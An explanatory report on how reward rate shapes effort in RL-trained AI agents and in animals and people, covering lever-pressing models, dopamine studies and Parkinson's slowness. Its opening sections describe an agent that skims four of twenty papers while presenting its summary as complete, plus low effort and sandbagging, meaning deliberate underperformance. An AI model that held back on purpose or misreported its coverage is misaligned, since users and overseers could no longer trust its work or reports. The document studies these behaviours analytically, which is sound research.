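# Reward rate, effort and underperformance in AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

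## The question, and what effort and reward mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts at practice tasks and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

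Suppose someone gives such an agent two jobs. The first is to fix a bug in a program that has thorough automatic tests. The agent reads the relevant files, tries a fix, finds that two tests still fail, tries again, and stops when they all pass. The second job is to summarise what twenty papers conclude about a medical treatment. The agent opens four of them, reads little beyond the abstracts, and hands over two fluent pages that appear to cover all twenty.

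The case is fictional, but *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an account by the AI safety group Redwood Research of working with Anthropic's Claude models, describes careless work on tasks that are hard to check. It suggests that an AI may be "lazy" on parts that no program could grade. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, automatic tests suit code because it is usually clear whether a program runs and passes, whereas experts may disagree about whether a research synthesis is comprehensive, and a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards. Thorough work on bugs therefore probably raised the agent's score a good deal during training, while thorough work on summaries may have barely raised it.

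That history might explain the agent's performance that afternoon. It might have learned to work hard on the kinds of task where hard work was rewarded, and to do the minimum elsewhere. But it might also be bad at summarising research, or be good at it and hold back on purpose. The explanation matters because better grading would help with the habit of doing the minimum but might do nothing about deliberate holding back.

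### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, each about as long as a short word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is selected. An agent calls its tools by writing tokens that the surrounding software reads as commands. The rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is the *policy*. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, with its billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer.

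A *grader* turns each rollout into a number, the *reward*. Some graders are simple. The lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20 and assigning a reward of 1 if the extracted answer equals 77. Graders for coding agents are more complex. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a program that resets a fresh copy of the code to its starting state, applies the agent's changes, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 only if every test that used to fail now passes and every test that used to pass still does. Otherwise it is 0, so a patch that is one line short of correct gets the same reward as a useless one.

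This works where a program can recognise a right answer. Where no reference answer exists, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaces the exact check with a learned model that judges the response. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast and cheap but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Models can handle free-form work but need calibration against human graders. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. Real training runs mix these graders, as the lecture also points out, so "checkable" and "uncheckable" are ends of a range.

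The reward has to become a change in the policy, and this happens through the *advantage*: how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. Take eight rollouts on the same bug, of which three pass. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. With that average as the baseline, each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.625 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.375. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes the basic update as

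$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives action $a$ in situation $s$, and $A$ is the advantage. (Lambert uses a more general symbol in place of $A$, since other scores can be used there.) The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The training program then samples new rollouts from the changed policy and repeats the process, often for thousands of rounds.

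Agents often receive a single reward at the end of a rollout. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes the common setup, in which a verifier scores the finished rollout and the training program compares that score with those of other attempts at the same prompt. This comparison gives the rollout's advantage, which many methods also divide by the spread of scores within the group. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so if the rollout succeeds, its pointless searches become more likely along with its well-chosen ones. The procedure doesn't reward diligence directly, and careful reading becomes more common only if rollouts that include it tend to score higher than those that don't.

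### What counts as effort

In this report, effort means the costly resources that an agent puts into a task, rather than strain. For an AI agent, these resources are mainly tokens, tool calls, steps and time.

 Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, count tokens alone and subtract a fixed cost for each one from the task's reward. That charge is an example of an *effort cost*, meaning anything that makes extra effort lower the agent's objective. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, use a weighted sum instead:

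$$C = w_1 t + w_2 k + w_3 c + w_4 f$$

Here $t$ is elapsed time, $k$ the number of tokens, $c$ the number of tool calls and $f$ the number of different files the agent reads in full. Choosing different weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ can reverse which of two rollouts counts as more effortful, so Yin and Feng also report each quantity separately.

A step, also called a turn, is one round of acting and seeing the result. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains agents to write tests for code, caps a rollout at 60 turns and 900 seconds and penalizes successful rollouts that run longer than necessary. Elapsed time is the least reliable of these measures because a busy server or slow website can lengthen it even when the agent does no more work.

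Persistence needs its own measure, such as the number of attempts an agent makes before it quits or the way the rollout ended. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents pursue a patient's case through many actions, separates unfinished runs that the agent ended itself, with actions still available, from those that reached the limit on actions.

These measures can disagree. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a case in which a model at a higher effort setting wrote more tokens and made fewer tool calls. Did it try harder? By one count yes, by the other no. The opposite trade occurs too: Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, describe agents that reason less within each call and make up for it with more calls. (An effort setting is a control that the user turns before the task starts. How much work an agent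 does at a fixed setting, on one kind of task compared with another, is a separate matter, and it is the one at issue in the story of the bug and the summary.)

None of these measures shows quality either, since an agent can spend thousands of tokens checking the wrong thing. Stopping early can also be correct. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) looks at tasks that an agent cannot complete with the tools it has, where persisting only wastes tokens. A low count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the task required. Yin and Feng define that amount as the least effort a rollout can use and still succeed with a chosen reliability. They leave failed runs out of their measure of waste, since a run that fails with little effort is not efficient. Their definition depends on a check that returns success or failure. The summary of twenty papers has no such check, so it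 is hard to establish even that the agent did too little, although four papers out of twenty strongly suggests it.

### Three ways for a task to pay badly

"Weakly rewarded" can mean several things, and an agent that responds to one of them need not respond to the others.

In the simplest case, the reward for a task is small. A developer might give a reward of 1 for a correct patch and 0.1 for a correctly formatted table. An agent that formats the table correctly nine times in ten has an *expected reward* of 0.09, which is the size of the reward multiplied by the chance of getting it.

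A task can also offer the full reward but almost never yield it. If the patch earns a reward of 1 but only one rollout in fifty succeeds, the expected reward is 0.02, lower than for the table. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines the success probability of a prompt as the chance that a rollout from the current policy is correct. This probability depends on both the task and the agent, and it changes during training. Some developers drop such tasks from the update. In one stage of training on code repair, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ignores any prompt on which none of the sixteen rollouts scores above 0.5. Anthropic warns that, with the strongest models, a pass rate of zero over many trials usually means the task is broken rather than too hard, such as one whose tests require a file in a location the instructions don't mention.

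The remaining possibility is a grader that barely distinguishes good work from bad. For example, a model that grades research summaries might give 0.80 to a hasty one and 0.82 to a careful one. The expected reward is far higher than for the table or the difficult patch, but the extra reading adds only 0.02. This seems the most likely description of the summary in the opening case. If so, "the agent works less where it expects less reward" may be the wrong way to put the hypothesis, because the agent may have had little to gain from working harder even though its expected reward was high. The same problem can arise with code. *CodeMidas* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that test suites can accept incorrect programs and patches.

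### Reward in training, cues in use

All of this happens before anyone uses the agent. Once a developer releases the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, no grader scores its work and no reward arrives. The user who wants the twenty papers summarised pays the agent nothing. (This may change. Redwood Research think it fairly likely that companies will in future run reinforcement learning on real usage.)

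In use, an agent follows a policy shaped by past rewards and responds to cues such as a folder of tests or a question phrased like a competition problem. If training rewarded thorough work when such cues were present, they may prompt thorough work now. How much the job matters to the user has no effect unless something in the agent's input conveys it. For example, a question on which a patient's treatment depends can look just like a practice task on which a quick answer scored well enough.

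The statement that an agent scales its effort to expected reward can be read in two ways. On the first, it describes a learned habit. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues for this picture of reinforcement learning in general: reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained agent need not pursue reward or represent it. On this reading, the agent reruns tests because doing so was rewarded in similar situations, and it skims papers because training never reinforced reading them in full.

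The agent may instead estimate on the spot, from whatever it can see, how much reward careful work would bring, and set its effort accordingly. That estimate need not appear in its written reasoning. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) similarly distinguishes patterns that particular contexts trigger from a reward-seeking motivation, which favours whatever actions the AI believes will lead to high reward. The paper uses the term "motivation" to predict behaviour and makes no claim about the AI's internal mechanisms.

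A judgement about reward and a habit can look the same in training but lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If an agent is told that a dull formatting job now carries a large bonus, its effort should change if it depends on a judgement about reward, but not if it is a habit tied to the look of formatting jobs, unless similar announcements also went with reward in training. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes the general point that identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour in use, depending on what motivated it.

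Turner's argument is about whether agents come to value reward for its own sake. An agent could judge what a grader would accept without valuing reward in that way, so the argument does not rule out such judgement. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen existing thoughts about what will score well. A mixture of habit and judgement is quite possible, and perhaps more likely than either alone.

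### Inability, low effort and sandbagging

*Underperformance* is a result below what the same model can achieve on the same task. *Inability*, by contrast, means the model cannot do the task well, however much effort it puts in. *Low effort* means the model could do better but puts in less effort than the task needs, without aiming at a poor result. *Sandbagging* means the model deliberately does worse than it can.

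Definitions of sandbagging vary. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) restricts the term to evaluations, where it means deliberately suppressing a capability the model has demonstrated. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes models that strategically underrepresent their abilities when this may be in their interests. Both definitions require a purpose, so a low score alone does not establish sandbagging.

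Multiple-choice scores can expose one kind of sandbagging, but they can't distinguish inability from low effort. *Below-Chance Blindness* applies to AI a principle that clinicians use when they suspect a patient of faking a memory problem: someone who doesn't know the answers scores at about chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know enough to avoid the right ones. But a test-taker who picks at random to avoid effort also scores at about chance. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025), which proposes its own statistical test, likewise contrasts strategic underperformance with genuine incompetence, which leaves out agents that are competent but careless.

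Any of the three causes could explain the skimmed summary. The agent may lose track of long documents, it may have learned that four papers are enough, or it may have some reason to hide how well it can read. A poor result that looks deliberate, but that nobody has shown to be deliberate, is best called *apparent sandbagging*.

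## How reward rate sets the speed of action in animals and people

The most exact theory of low effort comes from neuroscience and began with experiments on rats. In a common type of experiment, a rat sits in a chamber with a lever and a food tray and presses the lever at whatever pace it likes. A hungry rat presses faster than a full one. Until the mid-2000s, theories of reinforcement learning did little to explain this difference, because they covered which action an animal chooses (the left lever or the right) but not how fast it carries out that action.

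In *How fast to work* (2005), Niv, Daw and Dayan proposed a model in which an animal jointly chooses an action and a latency τ, the time it takes to complete that action. A short latency means a vigorous action. In *Tonic dopamine* (2006), Niv, Daw and colleagues developed the model and linked it more closely to the brain.

### The best speed for a lever press

Pressing quickly takes effort. The model sets this cost at C/τ, where C is a constant for the action, so halving the time doubles the cost. Pressing slowly uses up time in which the animal could have been earning something else. If its average reward rate is ρ, an action that lasts τ seconds costs ρτ in lost reward. This is the *opportunity cost of time*. The total is

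$$L(\tau) = \frac{C}{\tau} + \rho\tau$$

To find the latency with the lowest total cost, set the derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{C}{\tau^2} + \rho = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{\rho}}$$

The second derivative, 2C/τ³, is positive, so this is a minimum. If C = 4 and ρ = 1, the best latency is 2 seconds, with a total cost of 2 + 2 = 4. The total cost would be 5 at either 1 second (4 + 1) or 4 seconds (1 + 4). If ρ rises to 4, the best latency falls to 1 second, with a total cost of 4 + 4 = 8. A rat that still took 2 seconds would have a total cost of 2 + 8 = 10.

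So a fourfold rise in the reward rate halves the latency. (The main text of *Tonic dopamine* calls the relation inversely proportional, but the appendix derives the square root. Doubling the reward rate therefore shortens the latency by about 29%, not by half.)

The reward for the press itself is missing from this formula. It does belong to the full value of pressing, which Niv and colleagues write, in slightly different symbols, as

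$$Q(\tau) = pU - c - \frac{C}{\tau} - \rho\tau + V$$

where p is the chance of a reward, U its value to the animal, c a fixed cost per press and V the value of the situation that follows. Many experiments use a ratio schedule, in which food depends only on the number of presses. There, neither p, U nor V depends on how long a press takes, so all three vanish from the derivative.

The size of the reward affects speed only through ρ. Suppose a rat does nothing but press, and each press yields r on average. Its net reward rate is (r − C/τ)/τ, which is highest at τ = 2C/r. In the two cases worked above, C = 4. A reward of 4 per press gives a latency of 2 seconds and a net rate of 1, while a reward of 8 gives a latency of 1 second and a net rate of 4. The rat speeds up because every press now yields more, which raises ρ. If a single press in a long session yielded 8 while all the others yielded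 4, the rat would have almost no reason to make that press faster, since it would get the extra food either way.

Real animals do respond at least a little faster to cues that predict a larger reward. Niv and colleagues suggest that brief changes in dopamine may explain this, together with a preference for sooner rewards that their model leaves out.

### Why hungry rats hurry for water

Hungry animals sometimes work faster even for water, which does nothing for their hunger. The model explains this without assuming that the animal is confused. Hunger makes food more valuable, which raises the average reward rate, ρ, and therefore the reward the animal forgoes by taking longer over any action. Time spent on water or grooming is time away from food, so a hungry animal should get through those activities quickly too.

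Niv and colleagues simulated both cases. When they raised the value of food by half, the simulated rat pressed the food lever more often and did other things, such as grooming, less often but faster. In the water case, they treated the experiment as one part of the rat's life, which also includes occasional visits to a home cage with food. Hunger makes those visits worth more, which they represented by raising ρ by 4%. All the simulated actions then sped up. They aimed only to reproduce the general pattern of behaviour and did not fit the model to measurements.

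### When speed changes the reward

The reward of a single action matters directly if the animal's speed or force affects the chance of getting it, or its size. One example is an interval schedule, in which food becomes available after a random wait and the next press collects it. The longer the rat takes over a press, the likelier it is that the press will pay. If the average wait is T, that chance is 1 − e^(−τ/T), and the best latency solves

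$$\frac{C}{\tau^2} - \rho + \frac{\Delta V}{T}\,e^{-\tau/T} = 0$$

where ΔV is how much better off the rat is once there is food in the tray. The new term is always positive, so the best latency is longer than on a ratio schedule with the same ρ. With C = 4, ρ = 1, T = 10 seconds and ΔV = 5, it comes to about 2.6 seconds instead of 2. Animals do press more slowly on interval schedules, even when experimenters match the timing of the rewards.

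Here a bigger reward can slow the animal down. If ΔV rises to 8 while ρ stays at 1, the best latency grows to about 3.1 seconds.

The opposite happens when acting more vigorously earns more reward. Suppose a task has a fixed length, and squeezing a handle with force f earns a reward of bf, while the effort subtracts kf² from that reward. The best force is b/(2k), which rises with the reward on offer. It doesn't depend on ρ, because squeezing harder saves no time. "More reward, more effort" therefore combines two claims, one about the average reward rate of the environment and one about how much extra reward a particular effort will bring.

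### A fishing game for people

People are harder to test than rats because most laboratory tasks prompt each response, which fixes the pace. Nair, Niyogi and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy*, avoided this problem with a computer game that 21 people played in a laboratory and 90 online. Players caught a fish with each tap of a key, and no on-screen cue prompted them to tap. The price of fish changed every 12 or 13 seconds, between 0.1 and 2.5 fictional yen. In real money, 3,000 yen were worth £4.00 in one environment and £0.50 in the other.

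Players tapped faster when the price was higher and when the yen were worth more, but this alone shows little, because each tap also earned more. Repairing the fishing rod was a better test. The rod broke six times in each environment, and the player had to tap another key five times to mend it, for no pay, while the clock kept running. Players in both groups mended the rod faster in the high-paying environment, as the model predicts for an unpaid action that delays paid ones. This differs somewhat from the case of the thirsty rat because, as Nair and colleagues point out, mending the rod served the goal of catching fish, and players could not choose when to do it.

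The effects were small. In the study's statistical model, taps were only about 4 to 5% closer together in the high-paying environment, although the pay was eight times as high. Under the simple formula, an eightfold rise in ρ would cut the latency by almost two thirds. Players may not have valued £4.00 eight times as much as £0.50, and there is a limit to how fast fingers can move. I would take the direction of the result as support for the model, but I would not rely on the square-root relationship.

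Among players aged 18 to 35, those who scored higher on an apathy questionnaire changed their pace more with the price of fish. They were not slow in every condition, and in the best-paying one the apathetic players online tended to be faster than the others. The pattern did not appear in older players, and Nair and colleagues split the online group by age only after seeing their first results.

Griffiths and Beierholm (2017), in *Opposing effects of reward and punishment on human vigor*, found that an immediate threat of punishment made people respond faster, but a high overall rate of punishment slowed them down. The slowing fits the same reasoning, since acting more slowly can reduce the number of punishments per minute.

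### Acting faster and thinking for longer

A high reward rate raises the opportunity cost of time, which can increase effort in some tasks and reduce it in others. A rat that presses a lever twice as fast is working harder, but a person who answers a question twice as fast may be working less.

Suppose a correct answer is worth R, and the chance of finding it after t minutes of thought is p(t) = 1 − e^(−t). The thinker should maximise R·p(t) − ρt and so should stop when one more minute adds less than it costs:

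$$R\,e^{-t} = \rho \quad\Rightarrow\quad t^* = \ln\frac{R}{\rho}$$

With R = 10 and ρ = 1, the best time is 2.3 minutes and the chance of a correct answer is 90%. If the environment gets richer, so that ρ = 4, the best time drops to 0.9 minutes and the chance of success to 60%, because the thinker could earn more reward by moving on to other questions. Raising the reward for this question to 40 restores the full 2.3 minutes. The best time therefore increases with the reward for the current question, decreases with the reward rate elsewhere, and stays the same if both are multiplied by the same number. The same would hold for an AI agent whose developers trained it to maximise reward per unit of time. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* similarly argues that an agent should be less patient about waiting when it could earn more elsewhere.

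In *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, Otto and Daw found that people answered faster and made more errors when their recent earnings per second were high. In the first experiment, 32 people (after exclusions) judged which of two squares contained more dots, completing as many trials as they could in twenty minutes. Each trial began by showing the sum that a correct answer would earn, which drifted between 5 and 95 cents. Otto and Daw found a similar pattern in two other kinds of task, one that required people to suppress a misleading impulse and one that required them to switch between rules. They interpret the faster, less accurate answers as a withdrawal of mental effort.

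Otto and Daw tentatively suggest that a high reward rate speeds people up by something like reflex, even where it doesn't help them, so people may not be deliberately withdrawing effort. Accuracy fell more than the extra speed alone would explain, and similar changes appeared in a task where going slower brought no gain in accuracy. Lin, Ristic and colleagues (2022), in *The Average Reward Rate Modulates Behavioral and Neural Indices of Effortful Control Allocation*, also describe more errors at high reward rates.

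A later replication made the explanation less certain. In *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history on cognitive effort allocation*, Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues (2026) preregistered their plan and analysed data from 68 people who did the impulse task. A coloured circle appeared on the left or right of a screen, and its colour determined which button was correct. On a quarter of the trials, the circle was on the opposite side from the correct button, so the easy response was wrong. Accuracy again fell when the reward rate was high, but speed did not change.

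More importantly, participants' recent accuracy predicted their performance better than their recent reward rate did. The two are hard to separate because only correct answers earned anything, so a run of correct answers raised both. Participants may have been responding to how well they had been doing rather than to a rich environment. In *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*, Embrey, Mason and colleagues take a similar view of why people avoid mental work.

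Participants in the replication also ignored the stake on the current trial, although the screen showed it each time. Perhaps adjusting effort itself takes effort. Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, told people about either the next trial or the next six, and found that people used the information only when it applied to several trials. If this explanation is right, experiments that change the stake every few seconds will underestimate how much people care about it.

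In other designs, the size of the reward or penalty does affect behavior. *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability* reports that people's odds of taking on an effortful task were 60% lower for a low reward than for a high one in low-reward environments, and 42% lower in high-reward environments. The general level of reward in the environment had no significant effect by itself. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* reports that in a self-paced task, larger rewards for correct answers made people faster without making them less accurate, apparently because they attended more closely. Larger penalties for errors made them slower and more accurate.

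I think that missing out on rewards while thinking is a sound reason to cut thinking short, and that people sometimes become less careful when rewards come quickly. It is still unclear whether they do so because taking their time would mean missing more rewards.

### What dopamine signals

If animals adjust their speed to ρ, their brains must track it. Niv and colleagues proposed that tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level of dopamine, does this. Tonic dopamine is distinct from the short bursts of dopamine that neuroscientists associate with learning from unexpected rewards. The equation for τ* could be correct even if the dopamine proposal is wrong, so the evidence on each needs separate treatment.

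Rats that lose dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, press a lever for food less often. The drop looks largest when each pellet requires many presses. John Salamone and colleagues, who ran many of these experiments, took this to mean that dopamine helps animals overcome hard work. Niv and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation by cutting the reward rate, ρ, by 60% without changing the penalty for effort. The simulated rat slows down on easy and hard schedules alike. But when one press earns a pellet, the rat spends most of the session eating, so slower pressing barely affects the total number of presses. When a pellet takes sixteen presses, pressing fills the session and the total clearly falls. Press counts alone therefore cannot show whether losing dopamine lowers the reward rate or raises the penalty for effort.

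Nair and colleagues support the proposal by citing direct measurements in rats. On each trial, a rat had to put its nose into a lit port and then move left or right for a possible sugar pellet. Each side delivered a pellet with a probability of 10, 50 or 90%, and the probabilities changed without warning. Rats set off for the port sooner when they had recently received more pellets. The experimenters also sampled fluid from the nucleus accumbens every minute and measured 19 chemicals in it. Across 444 samples from six rats, dopamine had by far the strongest relation to reward rate, though it accounted for only about 15% of the variation.

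Faster recordings showed that dopamine also climbed step by step within a single trial as the rat got closer to a pellet, which a long-run average would not do. The experimenters concluded that dopamine signals how much reward is available from the present moment on, with distant rewards counting for less, and that the minute-by-minute link to reward rate follows from this. They then used light to trigger half-second bursts of dopamine just as the port lit up. Rats that were not already waiting there reached it sooner, with the median time falling from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds. The extra dopamine made them more likely to decide to work, but they ran no faster.

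*Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* found the reverse relation. Animals had to time their own licks to get a reward, and licking early tended to lose it. When the reward rate was higher, background dopamine signals were lower and the animals licked later. This fits poorly with the idea that background dopamine reflects the average reward rate, but fits better with the idea that dopamine follows how much there is to gain from acting now.

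Drug studies in people divide in much the same way. In *Dopamine modulates reward-related vigor*, ninety healthy volunteers took a placebo, levodopa (which the body converts into dopamine) or citalopram (which acts on serotonin). They picked out the odd item in a series of displays while the reward on offer varied. According to *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?*, people responded faster when the reward rate was higher, and the link was stronger on levodopa than on placebo. Niv and colleagues would expect this, but a drug that made effort seem more worthwhile might well have the same effect.

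Zénon and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost*, designed two tasks to separate these possibilities. Healthy volunteers did both tasks on levodopa and on placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken. In the first task, more force got the job done sooner. In the second, the duration was fixed and more force earned more money, as in the handle example above. If dopamine signals the opportunity cost of time, levodopa should increase force in the first task, but it increased force only in the second. In a computational model fitted to the results, levodopa changed the ratio between the cost of effort and the value of the reward but left the opportunity cost unchanged. On this account, dopamine affects how much effort a given reward is worth.

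I find this the most direct test of the two ideas, but it leaves a puzzle. In the formula for τ*, a lower C shortens the best latency just as a higher ρ does, so reducing C should have increased force in both tasks, unless the effort penalty took a different form in the time-saving task.

Other studies also favour the explanation that dopamine affects how worthwhile effort seems. *The role of dopamine in dynamic effort-reward integration* reports that levodopa made healthy people apply more force for high rewards without noticing it. According to the review *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, rats and mice whose dopamine is blocked or depleted work less for a preferred food and eat more of a plainer food that is freely available. They still like the preferred food but are less willing to work for it. Mental effort may behave similarly. People normally value rewards less when they had to think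 hard to get them, and *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* found that methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine, weakened this tendency. In *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure*, the same drug shifted fifty volunteers' choices from leisure towards mental work, but less concern for lost leisure could explain this as well as less aversion to effort could.

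*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 68 dopamine studies in healthy people, some of which measured vigor. It confirmed that raising dopamine increases vigor, by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.54). It did not identify the cause, because its vigor category combines tasks that vary the size of a reward with tasks that vary the average reward rate, and the dispute is over that distinction. The risk of bias was also high, because many of the studies assigned people to drug or placebo poorly or gave too little detail about how they did it.

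Recent experiments have examined the timing of dopamine signals. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, the vigor of people's reaching movements varied with both the reward they had learned to expect and how far an outcome differed from it, which suggests a role for fast dopamine signals. Nicolas Tritsch and colleagues measured such signals and found that changes lasting less than a second do not set the vigor of a movement already under way. DePape, in *Dopamine Acts as a Movement Support System, Not a Speed Controller*, reports that levodopa instead works by restoring the background level of dopamine. That finding is evidence against dopamine controlling vigor from moment to moment, but it leaves open what the background level signals. Answering that question would require experiments that vary reward and physical effort independently, as *Dissecting cost-benefit modulations of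 vigor during foraging* does with rats that run back and forth on a motorised treadmill.

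## Slow movement in Parkinson's disease as a change in the worth of effort

Parkinson's disease gradually kills the midbrain neurons that supply dopamine to regions controlling movement. Its defining symptom is *bradykinesia*, or slowness of movement, which comes with tremor, stiff muscles or both. Herz and Brown (2023), in *Moving, fast and slow*, review many measurements of this slowness and conclude that it is not simply a lower top speed. Patients, like healthy people, reach faster for a distant object than for a near one, but at any given distance they are usually slower than healthy people, and the difference grows as the disease worsens.

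The slowness can briefly disappear under extreme pressure, which neurologists call paradoxical kinesia. For example, a patient who can hardly move may run out of a burning house. This is rare, and Herz and Brown point out that most patients never experience it, even in wartime. But if it happens at all, some patients are able to move much faster than they normally do, and a theory of bradykinesia has to explain why they usually move slowly.

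### Fast reaches that patients make less often

In 2007, Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer proposed that patients can often move at normal speed but are less inclined to do so when a movement takes more energy. A rival explanation was that patients slow down to stay accurate, as most people do when threading a needle.

Seven Parkinson's patients and seven healthy people of similar age took part in the experiment. Each person slid one arm across a table on a cushion of air towards a target 6, 12 or 16 cm away, without seeing the hand. Each of the seven conditions set a distance and a range of peak speeds, from 17–37 cm per second up to 77–97. A condition ended only when the person had made twenty reaches within the range. After a reach outside the range, the computer announced "too slow" or "too fast". People could start each reach when they felt ready, and the session had no time limit.

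The patients were as accurate as the healthy group at matched speeds, which counts against the rival explanation, but they needed more attempts to complete their twenty reaches. Both groups needed more attempts in conditions that required higher average acceleration, and the increase was steeper in the patients. It was steepest in the patients with the worst symptoms, although seven people is a very small sample for a correlation. Tiredness does not explain the result, because both groups needed slightly fewer attempts for their second ten successes than for their first ten.

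Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that the patients lacked "implicit" motivation. People don't deliberate about how fast to reach for a cup, but the brain still has to choose a speed. The researchers suggested that it does this outside awareness, by weighing the energy a fast movement takes against the benefit, and that a loss of dopamine makes it favour slower movements. The idea resembles Niv and colleagues' model of lever pressing, except that here dopamine affects how much effort counts against a movement rather than the opportunity cost of time.

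The results could have other explanations. Herz and Brown point out that a patient whose speeds vary around a lower average will still produce twenty fast movements, given enough attempts. The successes therefore don't prove that the patient could have moved fast at will. Average acceleration also predicted the patients' difficulty better than energy did. It accounted for 89% of the variation across conditions in how many attempts they needed, compared with 73% for a measure based on the power used by the arm. Acceleration reflects how sharply a movement starts and stops, so trouble with starting and stopping could produce the same pattern.

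### Raising the payoff for speed

Mazzoni and colleagues did not vary the reward for fast reaches. If patients move slowly because moving fast seems to take too much effort for the reward it brings, a larger reward should make them faster.

In *The Effect of Motivation on Movement*, Shiner, Seymour and colleagues (2012) tested 12 patients who had stopped their dopamine medication for at least 12 hours, along with 11 healthy people. Participants pressed one key and then, with the same finger, another about a centimetre away. Moving faster made them more likely to win 10 pence in some blocks and to avoid a painful electric shock in others.

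Patients were slower than the healthy group overall. Both groups moved faster to avoid a shock than to win money, but the difference was larger in the patients, so they could evidently have moved faster when playing for money. After failing to win, healthy people sped up on the next attempt, while patients showed no reliable change. Shiner and colleagues infer that low dopamine makes patients insensitive to rewards but largely spares their response to punishment.

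The evidence that patients are insensitive to money is weaker than it looks. The estimated speeding after a missed win was 3.9 in healthy people and 2.2 in patients, with standard errors of 0.7 and 2.7. The patients' estimate is so uncertain that their true response could equal the healthy group's. The experiment also had no blocks without a payoff, so it can't show how much the money sped anyone up. And avoiding a shock may have been worth more to people than 10 pence.

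Another experiment with shocks shows why a comparison group matters. *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed* reports that the threat of a mild shock made patients' movements 8–9% faster and healthy people's 13–15% faster, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Suppose a movement takes a patient 400 milliseconds and a healthy person 300. If the threat cuts those times by 8.5% and 14%, to 366 and 258, the patient moves faster than before but the gap between them grows from 100 to 108 milliseconds.

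In *Motivational modulation of bradykinesia in Parkinson's disease off and on dopaminergic medication*, Kojovic, Mir and colleagues (2014) measured the time it takes to start a movement separately from the time it takes to carry it out. They tested 11 patients both on and off medication and compared them with 11 healthy people. Participants held down a key, released it at a signal and moved to a second key about 10 cm away. The first two blocks were unpaid. Participants earned 50 pence for every 10 milliseconds of improvement in the third block and £1 for every 5 milliseconds in the fourth.

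Patients started moving sooner when they could earn money, whether or not they had taken their medication, and they improved about as much as healthy people did. But off medication, the patients who improved most also made the most false starts. Kojovic and colleagues report that the movement itself got faster only on medication. Off medication, patients took longer than healthy people to carry out the movement in every block, paid or unpaid.

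The way people were paid may explain that last result. Payment appears to have depended on how soon they released the first key, which was also the measure the experimenters used when telling them how they had performed. If so, people earned nothing by moving faster after the release, and the result doesn't show that money cannot reduce this impairment. Even the healthy group's movement times did not change reliably across the blocks. The order of the blocks was also fixed, so practice may have contributed to the faster starts, although Kojovic and colleagues had found no practice effect in an earlier study of healthy people.

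### How much force a reward is worth

Other researchers have asked directly how much work patients will do for a given reward. In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2015) showed 26 patients and 26 healthy people a series of cartoon trees, each bearing 1 to 15 apples. Participants could refuse an offer or collect the apples, which had no value outside the game, by squeezing a handle with between 60% and 110% of their own maximum force. Chong and colleagues used these choices to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 6, the effort each person would accept half the time.

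For a single apple, healthy people would accept an effort of 3.2, compared with 2.4 for patients on medication and 2.3 for patients off it. For 15 apples, patients on medication would accept more than healthy people (5.3 against 4.8). Averaged over all rewards, medication raised the effort patients would accept from 3.9 to 4.3. It had almost no effect on their maximum force, which was also close to that of the healthy group.

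These patients were less willing to work for small rewards even though they were strong enough to do so. This may not explain their slow movement, because the patients whose willingness rose most on medication were not reliably those whose movement improved most. If a single change in the worth of effort caused both problems, we would expect them to improve together.

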